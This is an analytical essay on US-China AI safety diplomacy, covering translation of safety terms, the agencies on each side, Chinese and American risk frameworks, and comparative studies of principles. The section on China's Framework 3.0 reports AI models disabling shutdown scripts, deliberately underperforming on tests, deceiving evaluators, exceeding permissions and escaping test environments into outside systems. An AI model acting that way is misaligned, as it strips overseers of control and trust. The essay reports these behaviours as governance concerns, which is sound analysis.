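# US-China AI safety dialogue: differing priorities and concepts, and the prospects for joint research

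## What "AI safety" means in English and Chinese, and who speaks for each country

Most companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier AI, are American or Chinese. Both governments say these models carry serious risks, and people from the two countries have met to discuss those risks since 2019. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes what followed as a two-year freeze, which ended when President Trump visited China in May 2026 and the two presidents agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

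The records of these meetings are hard to interpret because the Chinese word for "safety" covers more than the English one, and because the offices that deal with AI in Beijing and Washington do not correspond one to one.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (freedom from accidents) and "security" (protection from attack or threat). Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), separates the two by the direction of the harm. Safety engineers consider whether a system will harm its surroundings, while security engineers consider whether threats in the surroundings will harm the system. A self-driving car has a safety problem if its perception software performs poorly enough to make it dangerous, even when no part is broken. It has a security problem if an attacker can take it over remotely. Zhao writes that Chinese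 engineers know the difference but have to work out from context which one is meant every time, because the paperwork lists both as *anquan* risks.

Using *anquan* for both safety and security can mislead a reviewer. Zhao imagines a carmaker that claims to have dealt with every hazard it has identified. An attacker who gets a malicious software update past the signature check defeats that claim. A reviewer who thinks of both matters as *anquan* may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and never demand an analysis of possible attackers. Zhao proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and calling security *anbao* (安保), a word Chinese speakers already use for protective arrangements. Laws and national standards have *anquan* in their titles, so Zhao expects the new usage to spread, if at all, through papers and textbooks.

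Translators into English have to decide how to render the Chinese word *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The translator of a draft Chinese AI law for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose between them case by case and said so in a footnote. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, wrote "safety/security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

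The choice of translation can change how an English reader understands Chinese policy. In 2018, and again in April 2025, China's leaders called for AI that is *anquan, kekao, kekong* (安全、可靠、可控). DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, translated the 2018 phrase as "secure, reliable, and controllable". CSET's translation of *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the state news agency Xinhua's account of the April meeting, has "safety, reliability, and controllability". An American who reads "secure" may picture a government guarding its networks against intruders, but on reading "safety" may picture one that fears the technology will hurt people. The editor's notes to DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 meeting say the right English is "rarely perfect, and varies by context".

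The last word of the phrase, *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), is harder still. At the same meeting, Xi Jinping also called for AI chips and software that are *zizhu kekong* (自主可控). CSET's translator wrote "autonomously controllable", which an English reader could mistake for a property of the machines. DigiChina prefers "independent" or "indigenous", because the phrase means free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. Xi thus used the same word for AI that humans can control and for a supply chain that the US government cannot cut off.

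American trade officials have encountered the supply-chain sense of "controllable" before. When Chinese regulators wrote rules requiring "secure and controllable" technology in banking, Washington threatened trade litigation, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker met Premier Li Keqiang, and Beijing suspended the rules, according to The China Project's *China and the Eight Guardian Warriors of American tech* (2017). By October 2015, the phrase was back in draft insurance rules. Foreign business chambers called such rules vague and discriminatory, according to Dawn's *Xi says China must speed up plans for domestic network technology*, while Chinese officials replied that they faced real threats, from hacking to terrorism. An American negotiator who remembers these disputes may well suspect protectionism when a Chinese counterpart asks for "controllable" AI, even if the counterpart only means AI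 that people can switch off.

### Four dangers that English speakers separate

English-speaking specialists usually distinguish accidents, misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. Chinese has a term for each, but the Chinese terms divide the risks differently.

Accidents are unintended failures, such as a model inventing facts. Chinese writers discuss them using *anquan* in its narrow sense or *kekao* (可靠, "reliable"), and these terms match the English vocabulary fairly closely.

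Misuse is harm that a person does with a working system, for example by using a model to plan a biological attack. The ordinary Chinese word is *lanyong* (滥用). In September 2025, however, two organisations under China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding guide to AI risks that describes some of what an English speaker would call misuse as a loss of control. China Daily reported that the risks it lists include "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The concern was that extremists or terrorists would learn from a model how to make such weapons.

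In English, loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The Chinese *shikong* (失控) has this sense too. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points to an appendix of the same framework that opens with human control and the principle that people keep the final decision, and to its proposal of "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Ding's translation also includes a term for a model whose values diverge from its makers', *jiazhi duiqi shixiao* (价值对齐失效), "value alignment lapses". Chinese experts clearly have the concept, but their term for it is broader, so two governments that promised to tell each other about "loss of control" would have to agree on which events they meant.

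The gap is widest over national security, *guojia anquan* (国家安全). The Chinese term also means state security, and Hellström's *Security*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political language, explains that this includes the Communist Party's hold on power. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. The China Media Project (2025) calls key aspects of the state's view of AI safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A chatbot that discusses the Party's history freely is an ordinary product in Washington but can be an *anquan* failure in Beijing.

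Ethics, *lunli* (伦理), does not fit neatly with these four. In English, "AI ethics" usually refers to bias, privacy and dignity, and many people who study these do not consider themselves safety researchers. Chinese officials and scholars distinguish less sharply between ethics and safety. In his 2025 speech, Xi listed "ethical criteria" alongside laws and early-warning systems, and the draft law, in CSET's translation, would require developers to prevent and control "possible ethical risks".

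Sun and Zhang (2024, in *AI*), two scholars at Tsinghua and Peking universities, divide the field into "technological safety" and "application security" in an essay on what the governments should discuss. The first covers dangers that arise inside the technology, including algorithmic bias and loss of control. The second covers dangers that arise from its use, including misuse by terrorists, unemployment and military AI. Framework 2.0 has a similar division but adds a third heading for "derivative" risks to society, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Two delegations could therefore prepare to discuss quite different risks under an agenda item called "technical safety".

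### English usage has moved as well

Official English usage is not fixed either. In November 2023 the British government founded an AI Safety Institute to evaluate the risks of frontier models. On 14 February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and focused it on national security and criminal misuse. Zhao uses the change to show Chinese readers that "safety" and "security" are not interchangeable in English.

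The United States followed in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation", whereas MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. In October 2026 the centre was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

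The centre's present remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives each reading some support. The centre still tests models for dangerous capabilities, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". But none of its six tasks mentions "safety", and none is devoted to accidents or loss of control. Other tasks are to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. American officials now talk mostly about security, which is one of the two meanings of *anquan*. This has hardly made agreement easier, since the threats they have in mind include Chinese models.

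### Track I and Track II

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I and unofficial talks between experts Track II. These experts often keep officials informed.

Sun and Zhang write that in Track I, topics often become political, quarrels over sanctions crowd out discussion of shared dangers, and the delegations arrive with different ideas of a good result. They propose that Track II experts look for a preliminary consensus before officials meet, or at least identify the disagreements, and review the results afterwards.

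In China, the official and unofficial tracks are closely linked. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) notes that Chinese academics are often the main channel for policy ideas and frequently advise senior leaders. Fu Ying, who urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Americans may learn something about official thinking from what such people say in unofficial meetings, though their remarks are not binding.

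### The bodies on each side

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leading talks between governments | Ministry of Foreign Affairs; Vice Premier He Lifeng in economic talks | White House; Treasury |
| Export controls (legal limits on selling technology abroad) | Ministry of Commerce | Department of Commerce |
| Binding rules for AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | No single regulator |
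| Economic planning, including computing infrastructure | National Development and Reform Commission | No counterpart |
| Testing frontier models for the government | No single body; several state-backed institutes | CAISSI, within Commerce |
| Dealing with other countries' safety institutes | China AI Safety and Development Association | CAISSI |

Even the top row simplifies who speaks for each country. In May 2026 China's foreign ministry announced the new dialogue, while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained its purpose. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reports that in New York that September, Bessent and He Lifeng discussed a communication channel for AI concerns. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the exchange within consultations on economic and trade issues. That format involves China's Ministry of Commerce more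 closely than the officials who regulate AI.

In October President Trump added a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President Vance and Bessent among its members. An intelligence chief therefore coordinates policy for the United States, while an economic vice premier has led the talks for China. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly named the people who would staff the planned incident channel, a line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

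The Cyberspace Administration of China has no American equivalent. Sheehan and Singer call it the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The China Media Project places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, which helps to explain why political content ranks so high in its work. The regulator guided the work on Framework 2.0, and the nearest American document is the voluntary AI risk management framework of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. Sheehan and Singer expect the Chinese system to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content had already taken effect by October 2025. The planning commission's 2026 work report called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

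CAISI has a nominal Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025. China was absent three months earlier when the US Commerce Department convened the first ten members of an international network of safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) suggests that the lack of a Chinese institute was at least part of the reason. CnAISDA's website and names suggest that it was meant to address a foreign audience. The website was at first only in English, and the English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name translates as "AI Development and Safety Research Network".

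CnAISDA is more accurately described as a network of eight existing institutions. Singer and colleagues found that it mainly represents China abroad and does not test models itself. Some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, though outsiders cannot always judge the quality of those tests. Its leaders credibly claim the government's support, but the exact relationship is unclear. CAISSI is a US government office that has testing agreements with companies. It has also published an assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. If the two governments wanted to compare test results, CAISSI could represent the United States, but China would first have to decide which institute's results counted as its own.

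### Three kinds of asymmetry

Sun and Zhang argue that official talks run into trouble because the US and China assess risks differently and have different goals at home and abroad, so they expect different things from dialogue. Three kinds of these asymmetries are worth distinguishing because they need different treatment.

Conceptual asymmetries arise when the two sides use a word that looks the same but mean different things by it, as with *anquan* and *kekong*. Patient work on definitions can reduce these asymmetries, and American and Chinese scholars have drawn up an agreed glossary to help do so.

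American and Chinese officials can understand "loss of control" in the same way and still disagree about whether it deserves attention before political content, jobs or cyberattacks. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing currently gives more weight to the opportunities of AI than to its risks, in rhetoric and in practice. A government's priorities can also change. In May 2026 Bessent said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors" (groups such as terrorists and criminals). By 10 November he was also speaking of human oversight and of assessing models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026).

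The two sides also want different things from the talks, which is a bargaining problem. Singer and colleagues think the Chinese government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks for reciprocity and warns that China will not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. Washington would rather keep AI risk separate from its technology restrictions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not up for discussion when Bessent proposed the incident channel in September. Sun and Zhang had objected to that separation two years earlier, arguing that restricting China's technology while inviting it to talk about safety makes trust harder to build.

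## What Chinese and American official documents treat as risks and ethical duties

Official documents show how each government ranks the risks of AI, but they vary considerably in legal force. The broadest Chinese document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. TC260 wrote it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China and released it on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice from the regulator's news account, 网信中国. The main Chinese foreign policy text on AI is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The White House published its own strategy, America's AI Action Plan, three days before the Chinese plan.

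None of these three documents is a law. China also has rules that companies must obey, including the Interim Measures for generative AI services (2023), the ethics review measures of December 2023 and the labelling rules that took effect in September 2025. The American texts with the most force are executive orders, which instruct federal agencies. One of these, issued in June 2026, covers government access to models before release.

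| Subject | Chinese documents | American documents |
|---|---|---|
| Stated first priority | Innovative development, alongside safety | Winning a global race in AI |
| Political content | Binding rules for public services | Conditions for models that the government buys |
| Access for other countries | Help for developing countries | Exports to allies and partners |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattacks | A listed risk | The main subject of government testing |
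| Loss of control | A listed risk and a governing principle | Research on control, without a heading of its own |
| Military use | Absent from the Global AI Governance Action Plan | Faster adoption by the armed forces |
| Who carries the main duty | Companies | Federal agencies |

### How the documents classify risks and assign duties

TC260 keeps the earlier division into inherent, application and derivative risks. Inherent risks include models that invent facts, biased algorithms and poisoned training data. Under application risks, the 2026 version has separate headings for agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and robots. TC260's introduction to the three classes lists a possible escape from human control as a derivative risk, along with effects on institutions, the environment, culture and ethics. Regulators are then to grade each risk by the setting, the system's level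 of intelligence and the scale of its use, and match their measures to the grade.

America's AI Action Plan has no such catalogue. The White House organised it around three aims (innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security), and it discusses risks where they bear on those aims. NIST's 2023 risk management framework classifies harms by who or what suffers them: people, organisations or wider systems such as the natural environment. If a hiring model rejected women, NIST's scheme would class this as a harm to people, while TC260's would class it as a defect of the algorithm.

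The Chinese framework is guidance, though companies have reasons to follow it. In an interview for CCTV's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, compared it to a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company, and said that following it voluntarily should earn a company its users' trust. Government departments are to write rules and standards and monitor the results. Companies carry the main responsibility and should build safety into every stage of a product, from design to withdrawal, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster's news service, 央视新闻.

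Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies wants to combine AI companies' own assessments with outside verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, said that China still lacks regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails on models. Unlike the American developer Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but its standards do allow developers to commission third-party assessments, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

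The binding rules impose firmer duties. Under the Interim Measures, a company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public is responsible for the service's output as if it had produced the content itself. If the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The measures do not cover research or internal use that never reaches the public, so the rules that Chinese companies take most seriously would not apply to a dangerous model inside a laboratory.

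The American plan mostly assigns tasks to federal agencies, and developers take part in government testing by agreement. The June 2026 order keeps this approach on paper. It calls for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaims any licensing requirement. In October 2026, however, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a de facto licensing system, because the Commerce Department had used export controls that June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks. American companies may therefore have less freedom to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests, although their obligations are harder to find in published rules than those of Chinese companies.

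### Political content as a safety goal

The Interim Measures list political duties first. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites subversion, damages the national image or undermines national unity and social stability. Bans on discrimination and protections for privacy, reputation and intellectual property come later in the same article.

Technical standards turn these duties into tests. The current one is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on basic safety requirements for generative AI that took effect on 1 November 2025. It builds on TC260's technical document of February 2024, which lists 31 risks, the first group of which consists of violations of core socialist values. Under the 2024 document, the provider has to write at least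 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. The model has to decline at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of another set, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. Developers therefore cannot pass by making a chatbot avoid politics altogether, because it has to give acceptable answers to some political questions.

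The labelling rules have a narrower purpose. Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn users. The rules help against fraud and forged news, which worry many governments, and also make it easier for Chinese authorities to trace content they dislike.

Content control also appears in the more technical parts of Framework 3.0. TC260 describes an injection attack as one in which malicious instructions cause a model to bypass its guardrails and produce illegal information. English-speaking researchers call this a jailbreak and usually test for it with requests for help with weapons or crime. In China, illegal information includes much political speech. If a Chinese laboratory reported that a model had resisted 98% of such attacks, an American reader would need to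 know how many of the test questions were political before comparing the figure with an American one.

The White House also cares about the political slant of chatbots. Its AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. Federal agencies are to buy large language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". The plan also asked the Commerce Department's testing centre to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. An answer about the Party's history that helps a model pass a required test in China may therefore count against it in an American evaluation. But the Chinese rules cover every generative AI service open to the public, while the American conditions apply only to government purchases, so companies can sell chatbots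 with any political slant to other customers.

### Development and access to technology

Both governments put development first. In Framework 3.0, TC260 calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*, 第一要务) and says regulators should leave room for error by letting companies try new products in supervised "sandboxes". The American plan opens with a race for global dominance, then covers deregulation, data centres and electricity.

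Chinese and American official documents differ over who should benefit from AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out 13 points for global governance, with AI safety tenth, after points on industry, digital infrastructure, open-source software, data and energy. The ministry wants countries that lead in AI to help developing ones with infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and datasets. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued a further plan. It covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development, and its stated aim is to narrow the global "intelligence divide", according to the Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

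Chinese writers treat this divide as a failure of governance as well as an economic problem. The fullest recent statement of this view is Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. According to World Bank figures cited in the essay, a few developed countries hold 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. Qing Yuan argues that countries without computing power or data in their own languages cannot propose topics or standards and end up adapting to other people's rules. TC260 goes further and lists export controls that cut off chips and software among the inherent safety risks of AI.

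Equal access suits China's interests, and China is not a typical developing country in AI. Chinese companies release powerful models for free and sell equipment for networks and data centres, so they would profit from much of what the foreign ministry recommends. The ministry's plan includes no funding figures or targets. But poorer countries do lack computing power and data, and many will have a vote in the United Nations bodies that the ministry wants to put at the centre of AI governance.

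The White House also wants other countries to use American technology. The AI Action Plan proposes exporting complete packages of American hardware, models and software to allies and partners so that they do not turn to rivals, and it lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as an aim. American delegates may therefore see a Chinese proposal on "capacity building" as a bid for customers and votes, and Chinese delegates can say the same of the American export programme.

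### Misuse, loss of control and military advantage

The documents come closest on misuse by criminals and terrorists. Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 of the Chinese framework proposes leaving sensitive material on weapons of mass destruction out of training data, to keep models from helping with such weapons. The framework also warns that open-source models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of openly released models, but they found the proposed remedy unsatisfying. It was only to strengthen assessments of how flaws spread from one model to another.

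Version 3.0 has a separate section on cyberattacks. It says that an attacker can now start a complex operation by describing it in ordinary language, and that defences relying on fixed rules and known samples may fail. TC260 adds that uneven AI development upsets the balance of cyber capabilities between those who have AI and those who do not. The day before the release, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times.

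Under the American plan, the Commerce Department's centre is to test frontier models mainly because they could be misused. Laboratories that receive federal money are to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. Both governments therefore fear that criminals will use capable models. Each also treats the other country's models as a threat; on the American side, the centre searches Chinese models for backdoors.

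The Chinese text is now more explicit about loss of control. TC260 lists models that exceed their permissions, deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the framework summarises industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, deliberately performed worse once they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 also includes among the cyber risks an agent that, with no criminal involved, attacks a network on its own initiative while pursuing a legitimate task.

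America's AI Action Plan has no heading for such cases, but it acknowledges that developers poorly understand the inner workings of their most advanced systems. Under the plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), control and resistance to attack. The stated reason is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. Safety researchers would probably welcome this work whatever the reason, but a programme that starts from military needs is difficult to share with China.

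The clearest omission on the Chinese side is military AI, which the foreign ministry's 13 points do not mention. The White House, by contrast, wants the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to preserve American military pre-eminence. The omission is weak evidence of what the Chinese military is doing, because China handles the subject in separate papers and forums, such as a position paper on military AI that it submitted to a United Nations arms-control meeting in 2021. Qing Yuan does discuss it, and raises three concerns that are reasonable but contain no information about Chinese weapons: automated command systems shorten the time for decisions, an algorithm's misjudgement could quickly escalate a conflict, and international law does not settle who would be guilty of a war crime.

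### Ethics: individuals, society and the state

A common account holds that Western governments base AI ethics on individual rights, while China bases it on collective welfare as the state defines it. Qing Yuan gives a version of this account in *Qiushi*, writing that Europe and the United States treat the separate individual as the source of value, while developing countries hold that individual and public interests form a "dialectical unity" and care more about a fair chance to develop. The essay attributes disagreements over autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data to this difference.

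China's ethics review measures support the contrast only in part. Universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies that do ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee, and certain projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include work on algorithms that can mobilise the public or steer its opinions, which is a concern about social order. They also include two kinds of system that a European ethics committee would ask about too: highly autonomous systems that make decisions where people's safety or health is at risk, and combinations of humans and machines that strongly affect a person's behaviour, emotions or health.

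Chinese documents contain many protections for individuals. TC260 lists discrimination by algorithms, leaks of personal data and false statements about real people as risks. In its pages on robots, it adds emotional dependence, manipulation, intrusion on a person's bodily boundaries and accidents for which nobody is clearly liable. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them, and refuse a decision made only by automated means. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions privacy, bias and the rights of women and children.

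American documents also contain values that the government defines. An order that accompanied the AI Action Plan, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and gives examples of ideas it considers distortions. National dominance is a collective goal too. Protections for individuals appear mainly in rules for the government's own conduct. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, keep people in charge and offer a way to appeal. People harmed by a private company's algorithm have to rely on older laws against discrimination or fraud, or on state laws.

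"The West" is also too broad a category for this comparison. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, including certain forms of social scoring, and places duties on private companies to protect fundamental rights. The White House regards much regulation of this kind as a burden, and its plan suggests that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. The European Union is closer to China than to the United States in its willingness to impose requirements on companies before they release a product. Qing Yuan's description does not fit all developing countries either. The constitutions of India and Brazil, for example, guarantee individual rights.

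The contrast is clearest where a person's rights conflict with the interests of the state. Most of the Chinese protections cover harm from companies, criminals and faulty machines, and none of the documents discussed here gives users a right to political information that the authorities have forbidden. The two sides' texts are much closer on bias, privacy and human oversight of decisions, so a dialogue on ethics could make progress on hiring software or care robots but fail immediately on censorship.

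### How Chinese wording on loss of control has grown stronger

The Chinese framework first included an explicit loss-of-control scenario in September 2024, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). According to The Straits Times' summary, the document does not rule out that AI would one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

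A year later, version 2.0 added that a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might precede these events. It also introduced the governing principle of trustworthy application and "preventing loss of control". Sheehan and Singer note that Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important changes. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the internet regulator's website that the framework guards national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

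In guidelines for agents issued in May 2026, the regulator and other departments named "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The guidelines call for developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour and at recovering from it, and for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions. By July Xi Jinping was saying that AI should "always remain under human control".

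Version 3.0 now describes part of the danger as present rather than future, since the box on shutdown scripts and escapes from test environments covers things that models had reportedly done. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed human foresight and control. It also calls for research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

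On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an essay by Qing Yuan that lists deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and military AI among the risks that cross borders. The essay calls the loss of human control even more alarming. It says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. In English, an intelligence explosion usually means a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take the essay's term, *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), more loosely as an "intelligence burst". The looser reading does not soften the warning much, because the same sentence mentions unexpected goals and a threat to human survival.

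Qing Yuan's proposals are milder than the essay's warning about human survival. Qing Yuan wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans that keep AI under human control, together with red lines that nobody may cross, but does not specify where to draw those lines or ask anyone to slow down. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room for experiments. The essay's sentence on human survival, taken literally, would imply starting with the most dangerous subject, but Qing Yuan suggests that countries begin with less sensitive ones such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief.

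### Policy, diplomacy or both

Observers disagree about whether Chinese officials write about loss of control mainly to impress foreigners or to address a domestic audience. The documents are an early sign of coming rules if the audience is domestic, but otherwise they reveal little about what Beijing will require of its own companies.

Sheehan and Singer considered whether version 2.0 of the framework was meant for a foreign or a domestic audience. They saw signs of a foreign audience in the official English translation, the calls for countries to share information about threats, and the stated aim of carrying out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. But TC260 had released the framework during China's cybersecurity week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met only a week later. The first version had also led to a plan for technical standards within four months.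 They concluded that the framework was meant mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, and that abroad it served as an example without preparing any particular agreement.

The same reasoning applies to version 3.0. TC260 again chose the cybersecurity week and supplied an English text, and this time it also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organisation, a new Shanghai-based body initiated by China. The May guidelines on agents strengthen the case for a domestic purpose because they set out what Chinese developers should build, including how to interrupt an agent. Such rules would hardly be necessary if the only aim were to make a good impression at the United Nations.

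On the day TC260 released version 3.0, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presents his remark as a response to the heads of American laboratories, who had just called for slower development. If so, the ministry publicly dismissed a fear that China's own experts had written into an official document.

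Guo's remark seems less contradictory in the Chinese report, CCTV4's *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (2026). A journalist asks about American companies that describe China's AI as a threat to the United States, and Guo criticises the spreading of "threat narratives" (*weixie xushi*, 威胁叙事). Guo may have been objecting to the portrayal of China, and perhaps to a slowdown that would preserve an American lead, without denying that AI could escape control. The remark is weak evidence that Beijing's concern is insincere, but it shows that Chinese officials will resist the subject when an American company raises it as an argument for restraint.

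The *Qiushi* essay is harder to interpret. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan thinks no publication of comparable authority had warned of existential risk in stronger terms, though others may see the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. *Qiushi* is the Party's theory journal and does not print a sentence about human extinction carelessly. Its website also reran the first part of the essay on 27 November with the warning intact. But the warning is one sentence in a long essay on international governance, which appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen. Both the subject and the timing suit a diplomatic purpose.

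The documents most likely serve both purposes, though the frameworks and the agent guidelines are better evidence of domestic policy than the essay is. Even in those documents, loss of control does not have the same legal standing as political content. A Chinese company already has to show that its public chatbot gives acceptable answers about the Party, but no comparable rule requires it to show that an advanced model does not resist being switched off. That could change, since Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

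## Studies that compare the two sides' principles to find shared topics

Chinese and American documents overlap on misuse, bias and human oversight of decisions, and researchers have tried to turn such overlaps into an agenda for talks. They choose documents from each country and code them by assigning each relevant passage to a category such as "privacy" or "reliability". They then look for categories that contain passages from both sides. Diplomats can use the results to propose topics that the other government has already endorsed in writing. But a category can also group passages that use the same word for largely different ideas.

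### Misunderstanding and disagreement

In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues compared Europe and North America with East Asia and gave a reason to expect common ground. They argued that misunderstanding plays a larger role in undermining trust between these regions, relative to fundamental disagreement, than people often suppose. They drew on published research and a July 2019 workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions rather than coding documents.

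One of their examples is the translation of China's 2017 AI plan, which set the goal of becoming a *zhuyao* (主要, "primary" or "major") centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese has no articles, so translators had to choose between "a" and "the", and some wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told listeners that China's government had said it would dominate the AI industries by 2030. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think the original suggests leadership and progress more than dominance. They are right that "the" was the translators' choice, but in the same sentence China's cabinet also set the goal of reaching a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications.

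Their other examples concern policy. China's social credit system was a patchwork of separate schemes, and most of the scores came from financial institutions, but Western commentators often described it as a single platform that rated all 1.4 billion citizens. Chinese observers tended to treat American privacy rules as those of the whole West, while Western observers underestimated how seriously Chinese regulators had begun to take privacy. In November 2019, China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that did not meet its standards for personal data. Language makes the problem lopsided, since Chinese AI researchers usually read English but few of their American colleagues read Chinese.

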